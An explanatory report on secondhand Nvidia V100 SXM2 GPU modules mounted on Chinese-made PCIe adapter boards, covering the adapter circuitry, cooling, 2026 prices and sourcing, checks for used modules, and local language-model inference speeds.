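# Used Nvidia V100 SXM2 modules on PCIe adapter boards in China's secondhand market

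## What are these modules, and how does an adapter board fit one into a desktop PC?

The Tesla V100 SXM2 is a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017 for data centres. A GPU is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and this one comes as a flat module that screws onto a server's circuit board. The modules reach the secondhand market as data centres retire them. A desktop PC has no socket for one, so Chinese workshops make adapter boards (转接板) that hold a module and plug into a PC's ordinary expansion slot. Buyers typically get a used module, a new board and a cooler. Those who write about their purchases mostly want cheap memory for running large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on their own machines. An LLM runs fast only if its weights, the numbers that make up the model, fit in the GPU's memory.

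Nvidia publishes the module's performance figures but not its electrical interface, so public information about the adapter boards comes from hobbyists who have measured or used one, sellers' listings and a little trade press coverage.

### The module

The V100 belongs to Nvidia's Volta generation. Its first datasheet lists 5,120 CUDA cores, which are general-purpose arithmetic units, and 640 tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication, the bulk of a neural network's work (NVIDIA, 2017). The SXM2 module peaks at 125 trillion operations per second (125 TFLOPS) when its tensor cores work on 16-bit numbers. It launched with 16 GB of memory, and Nvidia later added a 32 GB version (NVIDIA, 2018).

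The memory has aged better than the rest of the module. It is HBM2 (high-bandwidth memory), which sits in stacks beside the processor and delivers about 900 GB/s over a very wide bus. That speed matters to LLM users because the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again for every word piece it generates.

Nvidia also sold the V100 as a normal expansion card for PCIe, the standard slot and data link in PCs and servers. NVIDIA (2020) set the two side by side:

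| | V100 SXM2 | V100 PCIe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor performance | 125 TFLOPS | 112 TFLOPS |
| 32-bit performance | 15.7 TFLOPS | 14 TFLOPS |
| 64-bit performance | 7.8 TFLOPS | 7 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB HBM2, 900 GB/s | 16 or 32 GB HBM2, 900 GB/s |
| Listed interface | NVLink, 300 GB/s | PCIe 3.0, 32 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 250 W |
| Cooling | Passive | Passive |

The module is rated about a tenth faster than the PCIe version and uses a fifth more power. The bigger difference is the interface. The SXM2 form exists because of NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, says SXM2 lets GPUs communicate much faster than PCIe would allow but is harder to install.

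The module has both NVLink and PCIe links, although the datasheet's interface row could suggest that it has only NVLink. Inside a server, the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink and with the host processor over PCIe. An adapter board therefore only has to bring out the PCIe link and doesn't need to translate NVLink into PCIe.

### The adapter circuit

The best evidence for how the boards do this comes from *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket* (Benchoff, 2025). Nvidia releases the module's pinout, the list of what each electrical contact does, only under non-disclosure agreements. So Benchoff took a Chinese adapter board that was known to work and used a multimeter to find which contacts on the module side connected to which on the slot side.

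An SXM2 module has two dense connectors on its underside, of a type called Meg-Array that the manufacturer Amphenol makes. The Chinese board has room for both mating halves and carries only one. The empty position is the one for NVLink, which has no use on a board with a single module. The remaining connector has 400 contacts in a grid of 40 rows by 10. Counting the entries in Benchoff's map gives this division:

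| Function | Contacts |
| --- | --- |
| Ground | 170 |
| 12 V supply | 130 |
| PCIe data | 64 |
| PCIe reference clock | 2 |
| PCIe reset | 1 |
| Small diode circuit | 2 |
| No connection found | 31 |

The 64 data contacts form a complete PCIe x16 link. Each of the 16 lanes uses four contacts, one pair for each direction. Copper traces connect them directly, with no chip in between, to the edge of the board that plugs into the slot. The clock and reset lines are connected the same way. Another trace joins two contacts on the slot edge, as on any x16 card, so that the motherboard can detect a card of that width.

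Power comes separately, through two six-pin plugs from the PC's power supply. At its full 300 W, the module draws 25 amps at 12 V, which is why almost a third of the contacts carry only 12 V. Each of these 130 contacts carries about 0.2 amps.

The board has little else on it besides a fan controller and a three-legged component that Benchoff first took for a temperature sensor. The component's output stayed about 0.4 V below its input whether it was cooled with ice cubes or heated with 100°C air. Off the board, it measured as an ordinary Schottky diode, which passes current one way with a small voltage drop. It connects the slot's 3.3 V auxiliary supply to a single contact on the module. Benchoff guesses that it protects against reverse current or sets a logic level, but this can't be confirmed without Nvidia's documents. The PCIe slot's management bus and test interface are not connected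 on this board.

The adapter board can be this simple because the module is already a complete PCIe device. The module has its own memory, as well as regulators that turn 12 V into the much lower voltages the chip needs. The adapter mostly just connects the module to the PC and does little conversion.

An LLM also needs little bandwidth from the link once it is running. In *Solebox*, a write-up of a small home-built LLM computer, Benchoff put a V100 on a bridge card of this kind into a slot with only eight working lanes, and the module connected at full PCIe 3.0 speed over those eight. With a model loaded into the GPU's memory, traffic took up 1 to 2% of the link's capacity. The write-up is inconsistent about whether the module had 16 or 32 GB, but this doesn't affect the result.

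The power plugs are a weaker point. The PCIe standard rates a six-pin plug at 75 W, so two of them are rated to supply 150 W, half of what the module may draw. Good cables can carry more than that, and LLM use seldom pushes the module to its limit, but a buyer who runs it at full power on such a board relies on the cables exceeding their rating. Other boards avoid this problem. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* describes one that the YouTuber Hardware Haven used in 2026, with three fan headers and two eight-pin plugs rated at 150 W each. It also holds a single module and has no NVLink.

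### Why the boards were hard to design

Although the circuit is mostly wire, a lack of information kept hobbyists from widely making their own boards. In *S.X.M/specifications*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone designing a system around the V100 asked for documentation on SXM and NVLink and was told that only server manufacturers could get the form factor and that everyone else should use the PCIe card. Another user replied, "Tell that to the Chinese…"

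Without documents, a designer has to work out what each of the 400 contacts carries, and a mistake can put 12 V into a data line of the only module available for testing. The connector must also sit exactly between the eight screws that hold the module. Benchoff had no proper measuring machine and took every dimension from the Chinese board with digital calipers, using the screw standoffs as reference points. The resulting footprint fits a real module. Benchoff does not report powering up a board made from the published files, but argues that a faithful copy of a working card should work. That is reasonable for the wiring but less certain for the data lanes, because each carries eight billion bits a second and the shape and spacing of the traces matter as well as where they lead.

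There is no public account of how the Chinese designers got the pinout. They may have measured a server board, as Benchoff did, or someone may have had the documents.

They certainly had it before 2025. Benchoff describes the board as effectively identical to one the blogger l4rz bought earlier. *V100MAXXING*, an anonymous hobbyist's guide to cheap V100 systems, presents single-module adapters as an alternative that was awkward to find outside China. Readers could pay a large markup on eBay, commission one from a seller on the freelance site Fiverr, or learn to order from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The boards in that guide match Benchoff's description, with one socket, two power plugs and no NVLink.

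Without an adapter, buyers bought a whole server, which is the guide's main recommendation. One example is Gigabyte's T180-G20, which has sockets for four modules. Its intended power source was nearly impossible to find used, so the hobbyist wired two HP server power supplies to it by hand, using breakout boards made for cryptocurrency miners. An adapter card with two standard plugs is considerably simpler.

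### Boards for several modules, and a card without one

A single-module adapter leaves NVLink, the feature SXM2 was built around, unused. This makes no difference with one GPU, but it can matter with several, because a model too large for one module has to be split, and the parts then exchange data constantly. Some makers therefore sell larger boards that have both connectors for each module and link the modules over NVLink.

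Online sellers offer boards that hold two or four modules. Fruugo's *Professional Two SXM2 GPU Base Platform With Fast Speed NVLink Interconnects* is an unbranded two-module board. Alibaba's *V100 SXM2 4-Card GPU Baseboard* is a four-module board made in Guangdong and advertised with NVLink at "300GB/s". The seller also says this bare board has a DVI port and room for 128 GB of RAM, and marks it as both new and used, so the specifications deserve little trust beyond the basic description. Another Alibaba seller offers a finished box, *4-GPU NVLink GPU Dock with 4x V100 SXM2 Full Interconnect*, and rates it at 1,200 W, four times the maximum for one module.

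*The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible* says that a firm called 39com makes the two-module board and that an affiliated firm, 1CATai, makes a four-module board with the model number TAQ-SXM2-4P5A5. The evidence for these names is weaker, since the guide is unsigned and appears on a page of Anthropic's Claude service labeled "user-generated and unverified".

The guide's description of the four-module board is at least coherent. The board is about the size of a sheet of paper, sits outside the PC's slots, and draws power from a normal PC power supply. Four cables, each with eight PCIe lanes, connect it to a separate card in the PC. A switch chip on that card combines the four links into one, so the motherboard needs only a single x16 slot and no special settings. Unlike the single-module adapter, this arrangement puts active electronics between the modules and the PC.

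Two of the guide's claims about NVLink need correcting. It gives the speed as about 300 GB/s for each pair of modules, but Nvidia's 300 GB/s figure is the total for one module over all its links. On a board where each of four modules connects directly to the other three, an even split leaves about 100 GB/s per pair, which is still roughly three times the PCIe figure. The guide also credits 1CATai with reverse-engineering the NVLink protocol. The protocol runs inside the GPUs, so a board with no NVLink switch needs only the right contacts and clean traces between them. Working those out for the second connector was the same kind of job as Benchoff's, though probably a bigger one.

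A half-height card from 2026 does away with the SXM2 module. Its maker removes the V100 processor from the module's board and solders it to a new, smaller one that plugs directly into the slot. The HBM2 memory moves with the processor because they share a package, but the voltage regulators stay behind, so the new board must do everything the SXM2 module did, including supplying the chip with a large current at low voltage. The work involves heating and resoldering a package whose memory nobody can replace if it fails. Because there is no module stacked on a carrier, the card can fit into cases that a full-height adapter cannot. A single adapter leaves the module intact, so the owner can unscrew it and move it to another board or back into a server.

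### Cooling and noise

Nvidia lists the V100's cooling as passive, which in a data centre means that the server's own fans blow air through a block of metal fins. A desktop case doesn't have this airflow, so home builders have to add it, and most of their improvisation goes into doing so.

In the best-described build, from 2026, Oscar Molnar put a 16 GB module on an adapter that came with a heatsink and fan, and installed it next to an ordinary gaming card. Cockfield (2026) reports in *Industrial GPU Adapted For The Desktop* that the fan reached 82 dB and compares the noise to a lawnmower's. The reading came from Molnar's watch, so it is approximate.

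Molnar tried to slow the fan with Nvidia's command-line tool and a popular Windows tuning program, but neither worked, presumably because the fan belongs to the adapter and isn't connected to the GPU. Molnar then tested the fan's plug with a nine-volt battery and found that it was wired like a standard PC case fan but had a smaller connector. Bild explains in *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop* that the fan responds to the same control signal as case fans. A cheap cable connecting its speed-control and tachometer contacts to a spare motherboard header was enough to control it. Molnar now runs the fan at a tenth of its speed, can hardly hear it, and sees temperatures below 50°C under load.

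Those temperatures depend on how Molnar uses the module. The highest power draw Molnar saw was around 150 W, half the rated maximum, so the cooler had much less heat to remove than it would at full power. The build's one remaining fault is that the module sometimes disappears from the system after a restart and returns only when the PC is switched fully off and on.

Hardware Haven's adapter came without cooling, so the YouTuber printed a plastic duct to direct air from an 80 mm fan through the module's heatsink. Tom's Hardware reports that the module in this build draws 45 W at idle and has no video output, so the PC needs another source of graphics. Owners can cap the module's power in software to reduce heat, with a modest loss of speed.

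An anonymous buyer's guide, *Is Tesla V100 Still Worth Buying* (2026), warns that a module's reported average temperature can sit in the 60s Celsius while local hot spots pass 100°C. A cooler made only for the processor does not touch the parts at risk, which are the power stages around the chip and the metal plate behind it. The guide gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because the power stages handle the full current, and in a server the same airflow cools both them and the chip. The guide attributes many disputes between buyers and sellers to the adapter or cooler rather than the chip, and notes that adapter boards vary widely in quality.

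Water cooling is quieter but more expensive. FormulaMod sells a metal block for the 16 GB and 32 GB SXM2 modules. Blocks for other cards may not fit, because those in circulation have two screw spacings, 32 mm and 36 mm, according to *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible*. Pairing an adapter board with a low-cost ready-made water cooler is cheaper, but according to the buyer's guide, such setups often cool the module unevenly and the power stages incompletely.

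## Where do the modules come from, and what do they cost?

The modules come from servers that data centres have retired, but it is usually unknown who ran a given server. In 2026 a used 16 GB module cost roughly $100 to $140, and an adapter board $60 to $100. The price of the 32 GB module seems to have at least doubled during the year, reaching about $900 on eBay in November.

### Retired servers

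Nvidia made the V100 from about 2017 to 2021, according to *Is Tesla V100 Still Worth Buying*, so even the newest modules are about five years old. The best-known machines that used them were two US government supercomputers, Summit and Sierra. *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible* describes V100s as leaving service in waves and links this to both supercomputers, but gives no source for the link.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut down Summit, which held more than 27,000 V100s, in November 2024. The chain of custody for modules from Summit and Sierra is unknown, so it is unclear whether any reached Chinese sellers. The guide also advises anyone who wants 32 GB modules to watch for batches from US Department of Energy laboratories. Summit and Sierra are unlikely sources of these, because almost all of their modules were the 16 GB version.

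Cloud companies are another likely source. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out V100s by the hour, as did Alibaba and Tencent in China. But when a provider withdraws a V100 service, that doesn't prove it sold the servers to a broker, because it may have kept them for its own work or destroyed them.

Buyers can learn little about a module's origin from the hardware. According to the guide, a module from a server by Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer, is physically identical to one from an Nvidia, Dell or Supermicro machine. Chinese fleets are probably the main source for Chinese sellers because those servers were already in the country, but this is a guess based on geography.

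Whole servers also turn up for sale in China. Alibaba's *V100 SXM2 Eight-Card Deepseek Server 8x V100 32GB SXM2 GPU Server 256GB* is a listing for a used Supermicro machine with eight 32 GB modules at about £1,862, or £233 per module with the rest of the server included. At November's eBay price the eight modules would sell for about $7,200, nearly three times the price of the whole machine, so anyone who could really buy the server at the listed price could profit by reselling its modules. The listing is undated, though, and may be older than the price rise. The guide gives an even lower figure for the same model, about $970 with eight 32 GB modules, which doesn't fit its own estimate of $200 or more per module.

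Some V100s go from a data centre to a local reseller without passing through China. In Lon.TV's *The Cheapest 32GB Nvidia GPU You Can Buy for Local AI*, the reviewer buys a 32 GB card from a US firm, Server Parts Deals, for about $650. The card appears to be the PCIe version.

### What buyers have paid

A V100 cost about $10,000 new, according to Rocky's *Lao Ka counterattacks! The $100 NVIDIA V100 runs LLM performance faster* (2026). By May 2026, the YouTuber Hardware Haven had bought a 16 GB module for about $100, according to Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now*, which puts the adapter at another $100. Rocky also gives $100 for the module but seems to be describing Hardware Haven's video, so the two sources probably don't independently confirm the price.

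In July, Tom's Hardware found 16 GB modules from China on eBay for just under $140 (*AI enthusiast adds Nvidia Tesla V100 as loud as a lawnmower*). One reader doubted this, saying V100s had cost over $500 for months. Others pointed out that the article was about the 16 GB version and linked to listings. One seller offered a module for $140, an adapter for $60 and a heatsink for $50, and another offered a module with an adapter for $191 including shipping. Oscar Molnar, whose build the article covers, spent $266 in total, including about $66 for the adapter. That leaves roughly $200 for everything else, so he may have paid more for the module than the cheapest listing.

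The 32 GB price is harder to pin down. The ¥2,880 a card in Chinese headlines in November was converted from about $400 and isn't a Chinese price. It comes from 快科技's *绝不让绝密文件出办公室！律师用二手V100搭建私有AI* (2026), a news report on a lawyer's private AI server. The lawyer is probably the American in *A Lawyer Built a 10-GPU AI Server to Automate His Law Firm*, who practises in South Carolina.

It is also unclear what the $400 includes. The lawyer paid about $2,400 for each four-module board with its modules, or $600 per module. The board may account for the difference. Four modules at $400 come to $1,600, leaving $800 for the board, and *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible* gives $700 to $800 as the price of a bare four-module board from US resellers. If so, the ¥2,880 price covered only the module, with no way to connect it to a PC. The same report says the 32 GB version had since risen to about $900 on eBay.

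The table gives the main figures. The yuan amounts are conversions at 7.2 to the dollar, the rate 快科技 used.

| Date | Item | Price | In yuan | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 16 GB module and adapter | About 100 together, currency not stated | – | Purchase, in a reader's comment at Hackaday |
| Undated | 16 GB module | $130, earlier $180–195 | ¥940 | Hobbyist guide, *V100MAXXING* |
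| Undated | 32 GB module | $700, earlier $990 | ¥5,040 | Same guide |
| Undated | Adapter | $150 on Fiverr, $300–1,000 on eBay | ¥1,080–7,200 | Same guide |
| Early 2026 | 16 GB module | $56–99 | ¥400–710 | Unverified guide, *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible* |
| Early 2026 | 32 GB module | $200–450 | ¥1,440–3,240 | Same guide |
| May 2026 | 16 GB module | About $100 | ¥720 | Purchase, press report by Hackaday |
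| May 2026 | Adapter | About $100 | ¥720 | Same report |
| July 2026 | 16 GB module | Under $140 | ¥1,010 | eBay listings, press report by Tom's Hardware |
| July 2026 | Adapter | About $66 | ¥475 | Purchase, same report |
| Before November 2026 | 32 GB module | About $400 | ¥2,880 | Purchase, press report by 快科技 |
| November 2026 | 32 GB module | About $900 | ¥6,480 | eBay price, same report |

None of these prices comes from a Chinese seller quoting in yuan, so they don't show what a buyer inside China pays. The difference could be large. The four-module board that costs $700 to $800 from US resellers sells for $400 to $425 on Taobao, according to *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible*.

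### Why the server version was cheaper

Hackaday attributes the module's $100 price to how few people can plug one in. Adapters were once too expensive to change that. When *V100MAXXING* first recorded eBay prices, an adapter typically cost at least $1,000, which wiped out the saving on the module.

Cheap adapters should close most of the price gap between SXM2 modules and PCIe cards. At the July listing prices, a buyer could get a module, adapter and heatsink for $250, so a PCIe V100 with the same memory shouldn't sell for much more. Hackaday put the PCIe version at $1,000 or more, but one reader had seen PCIe cards on eBay at $350. Another gave $300 as the lowest price for a genuine card without a fan, compared with less than $200 for a module with an adapter and fan. If the readers are right, the saving from using a module had shrunk to about $100. One of them wrote that SXM2 had been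 the cheaper route for years, especially for 32 GB, but that this seemed to be changing.

Some cards sold as "PCIe" may be SXM2 modules on adapters. The same reader noticed that many eBay sellers fit the adapter in advance and don't always mention it. Alibaba's *V100 16G GPU Deep Computing Accelerated PCIe Interface Server* may be an example. It is a 16 GB card with a fan, priced at about £180. Nvidia's PCIe card has no fan, so the seller has either modified one or mounted a module on an adapter. The seller also lists a DisplayPort output, which no V100 has.

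### The memory shortage

Memory and graphics card prices rose sharply in 2026. 每日经济新闻's *显卡价格涨疯了* (2026), an article in a Chinese business daily, reported that by early August the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card, had gone from about ¥20,000 to ¥35,000 in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market. Shopkeepers there had stopped writing price lists because prices changed every day. Analysts in the article blamed memory makers for moving production to more profitable HBM for AI servers and raising graphics memory prices. Distributors pushed prices up further by holding back stock.

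Nvidia stopped making V100s years ago, so a shortage can raise the used price only by increasing demand, as people who can't afford a new card with enough memory look for an old one.

The 32 GB prices fit that account. They rose from $200–450 early in the year to about $900 in November, and the reader who mentioned $500 in July was probably looking at 32 GB cards. The 16 GB version rose much less, from under $100 to under $140. Popular videos and articles may also have raised prices by making the V100 better known, and Hackaday warned in May that the bargain would not last once buyers noticed it. But the Hardware Haven and Molnar builds both used the 16 GB version, so publicity alone should have raised its price at least as much as the 32 GB price. The larger rise for 32 GB suggests that buyers wanted the extra memory.

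The early-2026 prices are a weak point in this evidence. They come from the unverified guide and are lower than the undated prices in *V100MAXXING*. Compared with the prices in that older guide, the price of the 16 GB module had hardly risen by July, and that of the 32 GB module had risen by less than a third by November.

Two completed builds also suggest that $900 is at the high end. *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a machine that cost $3,500 in total, so its four GPUs cost an average of at most $875 each. *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a server whose GPUs, by the same calculation, cost an average of at most $788 each. Both owners may have bought before prices peaked.

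Another 快科技 report, *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), says that high-memory V100s carried a premium of about $200 in October, but not what the premium is measured against. If the premium is the price difference between the 16 GB and 32 GB versions, it is far too small to match the other prices. The report's wider point is that data-centre GPUs had stopped losing value with age. Rents for the H200, a much newer Nvidia GPU, had risen 143% since January.

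New card prices had begun to fall by November. 谢 (2026) reported in *高端显卡价格大跳水，一个月从1.8万跌至1.4万* that a high-end card had dropped from ¥18,000 to ¥14,000 in a month, although memory prices had risen threefold in a year. If V100 buyers are mainly people priced out of new cards, V100 prices should fall too.

### Marketplaces and ready-made machines

Inside China, people buy modules and boards on Taobao and on Xianyu (闲鱼), Alibaba's marketplace for secondhand goods. *The V100 SXM2 Homelab Bible* advises foreign readers against using Xianyu, because it works only through a mobile app and requires a Chinese phone number and a verified Alipay account. The guide recommends finding the item on Taobao's international site and paying a purchasing agent to order it, photograph it in a Chinese warehouse and ship it abroad. Agents charge up to 6%, and the guide budgets $50 to $150 for shipping, which can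 cost as much as a 16 GB module. Its cost estimates for American buyers depend on a tariff exemption that was due to end in November 2026.

eBay costs more but has buyer protection, and the sellers are often in China anyway. Alibaba's main site is aimed at bulk buyers. Alibaba's *Used V100 32GB SXM2 AI Computing Deep Learning Expansion Card with Fan* starts at about £272 each for an order of five and falls to £170 for a hundred or more. These would be excellent prices, but the seller describes a chip made on a 7-nanometre process with a PCIe 4.0 link. The V100 is a 12-nanometre chip with PCIe 3.0, so a buyer would want to establish what is actually in the box.

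Buyers who don't want to assemble anything can get a V100 in a finished computer. *You can grab an AI mini PC housing an Nvidia Tesla GPU* (Amir, 2026) describes the Ramata P99S, a mini PC with a 16 GB V100 for $699, and calls the GPU a bargain in a memory shortage. At July's prices, the module, adapter and heatsink would make up about $250 of that. Later in November, *The wildest PC deal we've seen for some time* (Jennings, 2026) described a "Rmatamini P99S" for under $500, with an 18-core Intel Xeon processor, 32 GB of memory and a separate graphics card. The model number is the same, but the summary doesn't identify the graphics card, so the lower price isn't evidence that the V100 machine became $200 cheaper.

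### A physics group's experience

The most detailed account of buying used server parts in China is a December 2025 talk at Tsinghua University, *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群*, in which 武 (2025) explained how a particle-physics group built a GPU cluster from secondhand equipment. The group used AMD's MI100 instead of the V100, partly because the resale prices of Nvidia cards swung so much that the group's leader compared the cards to financial investments. 武 mentioned the V100 in one line, as an option for people who want Nvidia hardware, and said its price is "not high" either.

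The talk is still useful for understanding how this market works. 武 calls Guangzhou the holy land for buyers of such equipment. The group found cheap servers in nearby Foshan, and memory and processors in Shenzhen. For the final cluster, a dealer with a large stock of one Gigabyte model supplied six servers, each with room for eight GPUs. The owner of a quantitative investment fund, who shared the group's interest in AMD's software, sold the group MI100s from the fund's stock. So at least some GPUs in this market are sold through personal contacts, without a public listing.

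The first server had many faults. The dealer had forgotten to update its firmware, so it didn't recognise the processor. One memory channel on the motherboard was dead, and the standard fan settings couldn't cool the GPUs. The servers also came without mounting rails, and the manufacturer didn't want to ship rails unless the group bought another server. The group bought one, then discovered that rails from a Dell model fitted almost perfectly and got six of them on Xianyu.

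武 also kept count of how many used memory sticks failed:

| Used server memory, 2024 | Price each | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung 64 GB, cheaper batch | ¥770 | 8 of 35 |
| Samsung 64 GB, dearer batch | ¥950 | 1 of 46 |
| Samsung 32 GB | ¥300 | 1 of 8 |

The two 64 GB batches have the same part number. If they were equally reliable, a gap this big in failure rates would appear by chance less than 1% of the time, so 武 has good grounds for concluding that sellers set prices according to the failure rate. Without returns, the cheaper batch would have cost ¥998 per working stick and the more expensive one ¥971. The group did return the faulty sticks, but it took three rounds. These are ordinary memory sticks, so their failure rates aren't direct evidence about V100s. The same reasoning may apply to V100s, though, since a dealer who tests modules knows which ones are bad and the buyer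 doesn't.

### How buyers check a module

*Is Tesla V100 Still Worth Buying* has the most complete set of checks, mostly for whether someone has opened or altered the module. It gives no failure statistics, so its thresholds are rules of thumb.

The date codes are a good first check. A chip marked 1828 dates from week 28 of 2018. The inductors around it, which smooth the power supply, often have date codes too and should be about as old as the chip. A module with a 2017 chip and 2020 inductors has probably been repaired. If an inductor moves under light finger pressure, its solder joint is bad, and the module may get worse even if it works now.

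Buyers can next check whether the module has been taken apart. A server operator has little reason to remove the module's retaining spring, and adhesive and a tight fit normally hold the metal plate under the board in place. If the spring, frame or plate comes away easily, someone has opened the module and may have replaced parts or rewritten the firmware. The module can still be usable, but a seller who describes it as an untouched server part is wrong.

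The V100 has error-correcting memory (ECC), which detects flipped bits and repairs single ones. The module counts these events, which gives a partial record of the memory's health. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, shows one count since the driver last started and another for the module's lifetime. A lifetime total under 20 is no great worry if it doesn't rise, but a count that climbs while the module is in use is a bad sign.

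A count of zero proves very little, because the recent count resets whenever the driver restarts and nvidia-smi can clear either counter. A seller needs no special skill to produce a clean screenshot. The guide compares a clean record on a visibly opened module to an old car with no miles on the odometer.

Retired pages are more informative. When a page, a small block of memory, proves unreliable, the driver stops using it and stores its address on the module. The guide advises caution above ten retired pages, partly because of the lost capacity. A page is a tiny fraction of 16 GB, though, so the better reason is that more of the memory may be about to fail, and nobody can replace it.

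The last step is a stress test with a program such as gpu-burn, which runs the processor at full load while the buyer watches for crashes and new errors. A few minutes of testing shows that the chip works, but not that the power components will last for months in a badly cooled desktop. Careful sellers run their own test before shipping and record the serial number.

Someone who buys a bare module can't run any of the electronic checks until they have an adapter, and if the module then fails, they can't easily tell whether the module or the adapter is at fault. So it can be worth paying a little more for a module and adapter that the seller has tested together.

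## How well do they run language models?

A single 16 GB V100 generates about 50 to 130 tokens (word pieces) per second with the models people usually run on it, which is faster than people read. It is weaker at processing long prompts, and newer releases of some important AI software no longer run on it. Most of these figures come from hobbyists testing their own machines, and the trade press has repeated many of them.

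### Why memory speed sets the limit

With one user, reading the weights from memory takes most of the time, because the GPU reads each weight it uses once per token and the arithmetic is quick. This gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, has about 6.7 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 13.5 GB. The V100 reads 900 GB/s, so it can generate at most about 67 tokens per second (900 ÷ 13.5). In *Solebox*, Benchoff measured 52.

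That measurement is somewhat doubtful, because the same write-up gives about 52 tokens per second for a compressed 7B model, which should have been much faster. Two other builds allow the same check. Oscar Molnar's blog, tymscar, describes a 27-billion-parameter model split evenly between a V100 and an RTX 4080, a gaming card with 736 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The developer Devon Bray ran several models on three 16 GB V100s, according to 快科技's *九年前的NVIDIA旧显卡翻身！3张V100合力跑AI* (2026). The ceilings below assume that the GPUs take turns on each token, and that Bray's 27B model ran at 8 bits, as his 35B model did.

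| Test | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchoff, Llama-2-7B, 16 bits | 13.5 GB | 67 | 52 |
| Molnar, Qwen 3.6 27B, about 5 bits | 19 GB | 43 | 32 |
| Bray, Qwen 3.6 27B, 8 bits | 27 GB | 33 | 24.3 |
| Bray, Qwen 3.6 35B, 8 bits | About 3 GB | 300 | 100.8 |

The first three tests all reach about three quarters of their ceilings, so the formula is a good guide for ordinary models.

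A cheap adapter board doesn't slow the GPU down if the whole model fits in the module's memory, because the weights then cross the PCIe link only once, when the model loads. Loading took nine seconds in Benchoff's test.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a model's size to a quarter, so a larger model fits in memory and the ceiling on tokens per second rises fourfold. Benchoff's target of 80 tokens per second with a 13B model depends on quantisation, because the ceiling at 16 bits would be about 35. Benchoff had not reached that target.

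The 35B model in the last row is faster than the smaller 27B one because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. All 35 billion weights must be in memory, but the GPU reads only about 3 billion per token.

It still reaches only a third of its ceiling. With so little to read, fixed overhead such as starting each small computation takes up much more of the time. A test in *datacentre under the desk*, by andrewleech, who sells V100 cards, supports this explanation. Google's Gemma 4 26B, another mixture-of-experts model, generated 99.8 tokens per second on Windows in a driver mode meant only for computing. In a different mode that takes longer to start each computation, the same card generated 56.8, and running Linux inside Windows reduced that to 47.0.

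### Long prompts and many users

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that this stage depends on arithmetic speed. The GPU can work on many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights, so memory no longer limits its speed. The V100 is weaker at this stage because its tensor cores are Nvidia's first generation and multiply only 16-bit numbers.

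A V100 can take minutes to start responding to a long prompt if the model doesn't fit in its memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends about 24,000 tokens of instructions before the user's first request. andrewleech found that a single V100 took about 12 seconds to process them with Gemma 4 26B, which fits in 16 GB, and about two and a half minutes with Qwen 3.6 35B, which doesn't. Part of the Qwen model was in the PC's ordinary memory, and the CPU had to do some of the computation. With a second V100, the whole model fit and the wait fell to about 13 seconds. The server keeps the processed instructions, so later turns took only a few seconds even on one card.

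Molnar's build processed prompts at 133 to 160 tokens per second, so it would take two and a half to three minutes to process the same instructions. The hardware alone can't account for that speed, because a 27B model needs roughly 54 billion operations per token, and the V100's peak of 125 trillion per second would in theory allow about 2,300 tokens per second. Short test prompts or poorly matched software probably explain much of the gap.

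Long prompts slow generation too, because for each new token the GPU must also read the KV cache, the stored record of the text so far. Generation on Bray's three cards slowed from 100.8 tokens per second with a 4,000-token context to 72.7 with 128,000. In one of andrewleech's logs, Gemma 4 generated 52 tokens per second after a 23,000-token prompt, about half its benchmark speed.

Serving many users at once also depends more on arithmetic speed, since one read of the weights can serve all of them. *NVIDIA A30 vs V100 for LLM inference*, by the cloud company E2E Networks, compares four V100s with four A30s, a later Nvidia data-centre card. The A30s had 24 to 35% higher throughput, although their memory is only slightly faster. *V100 vs RTX 4080 Super Pro*, by the rental firm Trooper.ai, reports 401 tokens per second for the V100 and 549 for the RTX card when running a small 4B model with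 many simultaneous requests. These figures are totals across all users, so they can't be compared with the single-user speeds elsewhere in this section.

### Tests of a single module

Hardware Haven's $200 module and adapter did well against two ordinary graphics cards in 2026. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the V100 generated 130 tokens per second and AMD's RX 7800 XT about 90, Tom's Hardware reports. The comparison with Nvidia's 12 GB RTX 3060 used Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller Google model, and included power:

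| GPU and setting | Tokens/s | Power draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V100, normal | 108 | 293 W |
| RTX 3060, normal | 76 | 235 W |
| V100, limited to 100 W | 95 | 170 W |
| RTX 3060, limited to 100 W | 68 | 171 W |

The power readings must be for the whole PC, because a GPU limited to 100 W can't draw 170 W by itself. The 100 W limit reduced the V100's speed by 12% and the PC's power draw by 42%, which makes it an easy choice for most owners. At idle, the RTX 3060 drew 35 W and the V100 drew 45 W.

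The RTX 3060 came out in 2021, and one reader objected to the article calling it modern. njannasch's *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* reports 98 tokens per second on a newer 16 GB consumer card, compared with 54.5 for andrewleech's single V100 running the same model. The comparison is rough because the RTX 5060 Ti test may have used more heavily compressed weights. The V100 was slower despite having twice the memory bandwidth, mainly because part of the model was held in the PC's memory during its test.

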